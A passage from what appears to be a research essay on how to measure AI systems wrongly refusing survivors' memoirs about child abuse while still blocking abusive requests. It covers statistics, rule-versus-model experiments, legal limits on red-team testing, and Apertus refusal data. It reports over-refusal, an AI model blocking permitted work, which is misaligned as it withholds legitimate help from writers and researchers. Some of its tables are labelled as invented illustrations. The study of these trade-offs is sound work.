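The last row is close to the refusal rates Anthropic publishes for its recent models. No group could find and label that many passages by hand, so a study of the best models has to use difficult passages, which models refuse more often. Its results would describe those passages and not everyday use.

Matching can reduce the sample size needed. Suppose a system refuses only the memoir in 6.5% of pairs, only the control in 1.5%, and both in 3.5%. The overall refusal rates are still 10% and 5%, but about 250 pairs would be enough to detect the difference, because matching removes some of the variation between passages.

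These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts based on the same text are correlated. If each source supplies m prompts whose results have a correlation of r, each group needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many prompts. TF-RefusalBench has 5,200 prompts from only 100 extracts, or 52 per extract. If their correlation were 0.5, the multiplier would be 26.5, and the 5,200 prompts would provide about as much information as 196 independent ones. For memoirs, five passages per book with a correlation of 0.1 would give a multiplier of 1.4. The 435 prompts would then become 609 passages from about 122 books, plus the same number of controls.

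Repeating a prompt adds less information than using a new passage. On TF-RefusalBench, chance accounted for 27% of the variation, and lasting differences between prompts accounted for the other 73%. Three attempts at one prompt therefore give about as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.73), or about 1.2, prompts tried once. The group should still repeat each prompt at least three times, because only repetition shows whether a user could succeed by trying again.

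If a system refuses none of 300 independent prompts, its true refusal rate could still be nearly 1%, since a system with that rate would answer all 300 about 5% of the time. Over a million similar requests, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 refusals.

The labels are likely to cost more than the prompts. With 609 test passages and 609 controls, three readers of each kind per passage and at most 150 passages per reader, the study needs about 73 readers. A sensible plan would be to make survivors' accounts the main comparison and start with smaller sets for minority writing and retellings, large enough to detect a gap between 20% and 40%. The group should announce the main comparison in advance, because with three sets, four tasks and several systems, it would probably find some gaps by chance.

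### Separating weak reading from an overbroad rule

To find out whether a system misread the memoirs or followed a rule that covers them, the group would have to change the model and the rule separately.

The broad rule could forbid any text that "describes the sexual abuse of a child", and the narrow one any text that "presents a child as an object of sexual interest". The rest of the prompt would stay the same. The group would give both rules to a weaker and a stronger model from the same family. Both models would take their policy from the prompt, as ShieldGemma does. The table shows invented error rates on harmless memoir passages under three explanations.

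| Cause of the errors | Broad rule, weaker model | Broad rule, stronger model | Narrow rule, weaker model | Narrow rule, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reading | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Overbroad rule | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 30% | 28% | 20% | 3% |

If both causes matter, a company that improves only its model or rewrites only its rule will see a modest benefit, and might wrongly conclude that the change was not worth making.

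If a classifier gives each passage a score, the group can record it and calculate the error rate at any blocking threshold. The scores could also show a difference between memoirs and controls when the classifier blocks neither.

This experiment works less well on commercial chatbots. Their makers have trained them on rules that a prompt cannot fully remove, so a chatbot given the narrow rule may still follow a broader one. Even if the narrow rule reduces errors, the model may only have become more lenient. To tell the difference, the test must also include texts that break the rule.

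### Measuring what the systems miss

A filter that blocks nothing would get a perfect score on every part of the study described so far. A company that trained on such a test could make its product less restrictive for novelists but also much more useful to offenders. A fair comparison must also measure false negatives. The obvious way to do this is to give the system sexual material about children, or ask it for some, and see whether it blocks the material or refuses the request.

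Creating child sexual abuse images is illegal in both Britain and the United States. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that US law forbids testing models with child sexual abuse material, "even simulated". The Seventh Circuit's ruling in *Anderegg* doesn't help testers much, because it left the charge of producing the images in place. An international team has a further problem because American and British laws on generated images differ, as Gullon-Scott (2026) discusses in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*.

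The law on prose varies more by country. In Canada and New South Wales, a researcher could commit an offence by writing test stories or by saving what a model wrote. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry body Tech Coalition, recommends tests that imitate what offenders do while staying within the law, but those two aims conflict for this subject.

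A group without special authorisation could test the same skill on a subject where the test material is legal. It could write a rule against glorifying arson, then collect news reports of fires and write stories that celebrate burning down houses. A good classifier would allow the reports and block the stories, and the group could count both kinds of error. This would show whether a model can distinguish describing something from endorsing it, but not how well it applies the distinction to child abuse, since companies train their models especially heavily on that subject.

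Another option is to divide the work. The outside group would prepare the harmless passages and keep them secret until the test, so that the company couldn't train on them. The company or an authorised charity would run its own forbidden requests on the same version of the system, with the same settings, and publish only the totals. Outsiders would have to trust those totals, but they would see both error rates for one system. If they could also choose the test date, the company would find it harder to loosen its filter for the harmless passages and tighten it for the forbidden requests.

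### Authorised testing in Britain

The British government accepted in 2025 that its laws were hindering safety tests. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that, as a result, companies could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, is meant to solve this by letting the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to people the government has authorised to test technology. The government does not appear to have made any such regulations yet, so the section currently gives testers no defence.

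The future defence could cover a wide range of tests. The offences the Act lists for it include making indecent photographs, possessing prohibited drawings, possessing a manual on child abuse and publishing obscene material. According to Hanson's letter, the government widened an earlier version, which covered only abuse images, to include outputs such as advice on grooming. Tests of chatbots could therefore qualify as well as tests of image generators.

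The Act defines testing as checking whether technology may be used to create prohibited material or help create it, or whether someone made or adapted the technology for that purpose. That definition fits a chatbot or an image generator well, but it fits a stand-alone classifier less well because a classifier only labels what others have made. Testing a classifier as part of a complete product would probably qualify, but it would help if the regulations made this clear.

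Authorisation would come with conditions and possibly fees, and the government could withdraw it. Breaking a condition could be a crime punishable with a fine. According to Parallel Parliament, Hanson told the House of Lords that both Houses would have to approve the regulations, and that the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's justice department wanted the defence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too. In its 2025 announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and child-protection charities as likely testers, and promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. The Act does not limit authorisation to companies and charities, so a university could apply if the regulations allow it.

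Strict conditions are reasonable, since a tester could leak illegal images or use testing as an excuse to collect them. But if only developers and their close partners receive authorisation, outsiders still won't be able to check the developers' figures. The regulations could address this by requiring authorised testers to publish both kinds of error, including how often a system refuses permitted requests on the same subject.

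### The New York bill and a federal proposal

OpenAI has backed a New York bill as an answer to the same problem. OpenAI's memorandum of support, *Updates to ‘Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act’*, predicts that the bill would protect "proactive actions designed to detect, classify, monitor, and mitigate" harmful AI-generated content. The exemption described in the formal title of the New York State Senate's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act* (2025) is much narrower. It applies to the offence of unlawfully disseminating or publishing an intimate image, and it covers acts connected with reporting or investigating possible crimes.

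Such an exemption could help a company that sends an abuse image to investigators. It would do little for a tester who causes a model to create one, because creating and possessing the image are separate offences, and a state law cannot provide a defence to a federal charge. According to Legilist's *S 3174*, the bill was in a Senate committee at its last recorded action, on 7 January 2026.

A change in federal law would address the problem more directly. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a proposal for a safe harbour from researchers at Stanford, including the policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn. It would let technology companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. An outside group would need similar protection to test the same models.

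### Swiss rulings as a test of misuse

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss family of models, built from public Swiss Supreme Court decisions about real crimes. It tests whether a model would help someone commit sexual abuse, especially of children. Because a court has already found the conduct criminal, the testers don't have to invent a crime, and nobody has to argue about whether helping with it would be harmful. The evaluation measures both whether the model refuses and whether its answer would be of any use.

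Apertus 1.5 refused such requests significantly more often than Apertus 1.0, and about as often as other open models of similar size. The developers also tested versions with the refusals removed, to see what the models could do without their safety training. Those versions were no more helpful than similarly modified models that anyone can already obtain. The evaluation has fewer cases about sexual crimes in general than about crimes against children, and Xu and colleagues describe its coverage of sexual crimes in general as partially complete. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, although they gave outside bodies early access to evaluate other risks, such as cyberattacks.

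The same report shows why the misuse result needs to be reported with a second figure. After each stage of training, Xu and colleagues measured refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench, where most of the questions are harmless.

| After this stage of training | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 24.7% |
| Comparisons of better and worse answers | 79.0% | 67.6% |
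| The project's charter of values | 81.5% | not used |

Xu and colleagues warn that refusing some of these questions is legitimate, so only the trend is meaningful. That trend is very steep, and most of the increase came in one stage. The new safety training looks successful from the misuse result alone, but could look like a serious failure from this table alone.

Neither result shows how Apertus 1.5 treats a court ruling or a memoir. The earlier Apertus 70B refused almost none of the passages in TF-RefusalBench, but that was before the new training. The developers have published the models from successive training stages, so an outside group could test each one on the memoirs and their controls. If refusals of memoirs jumped at the same stage as refusals on OR-Bench while the written rules stayed the same, the training would be the likely cause. An authorised tester could then run the misuse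 evaluation on the same models to see how much protection that stage added.
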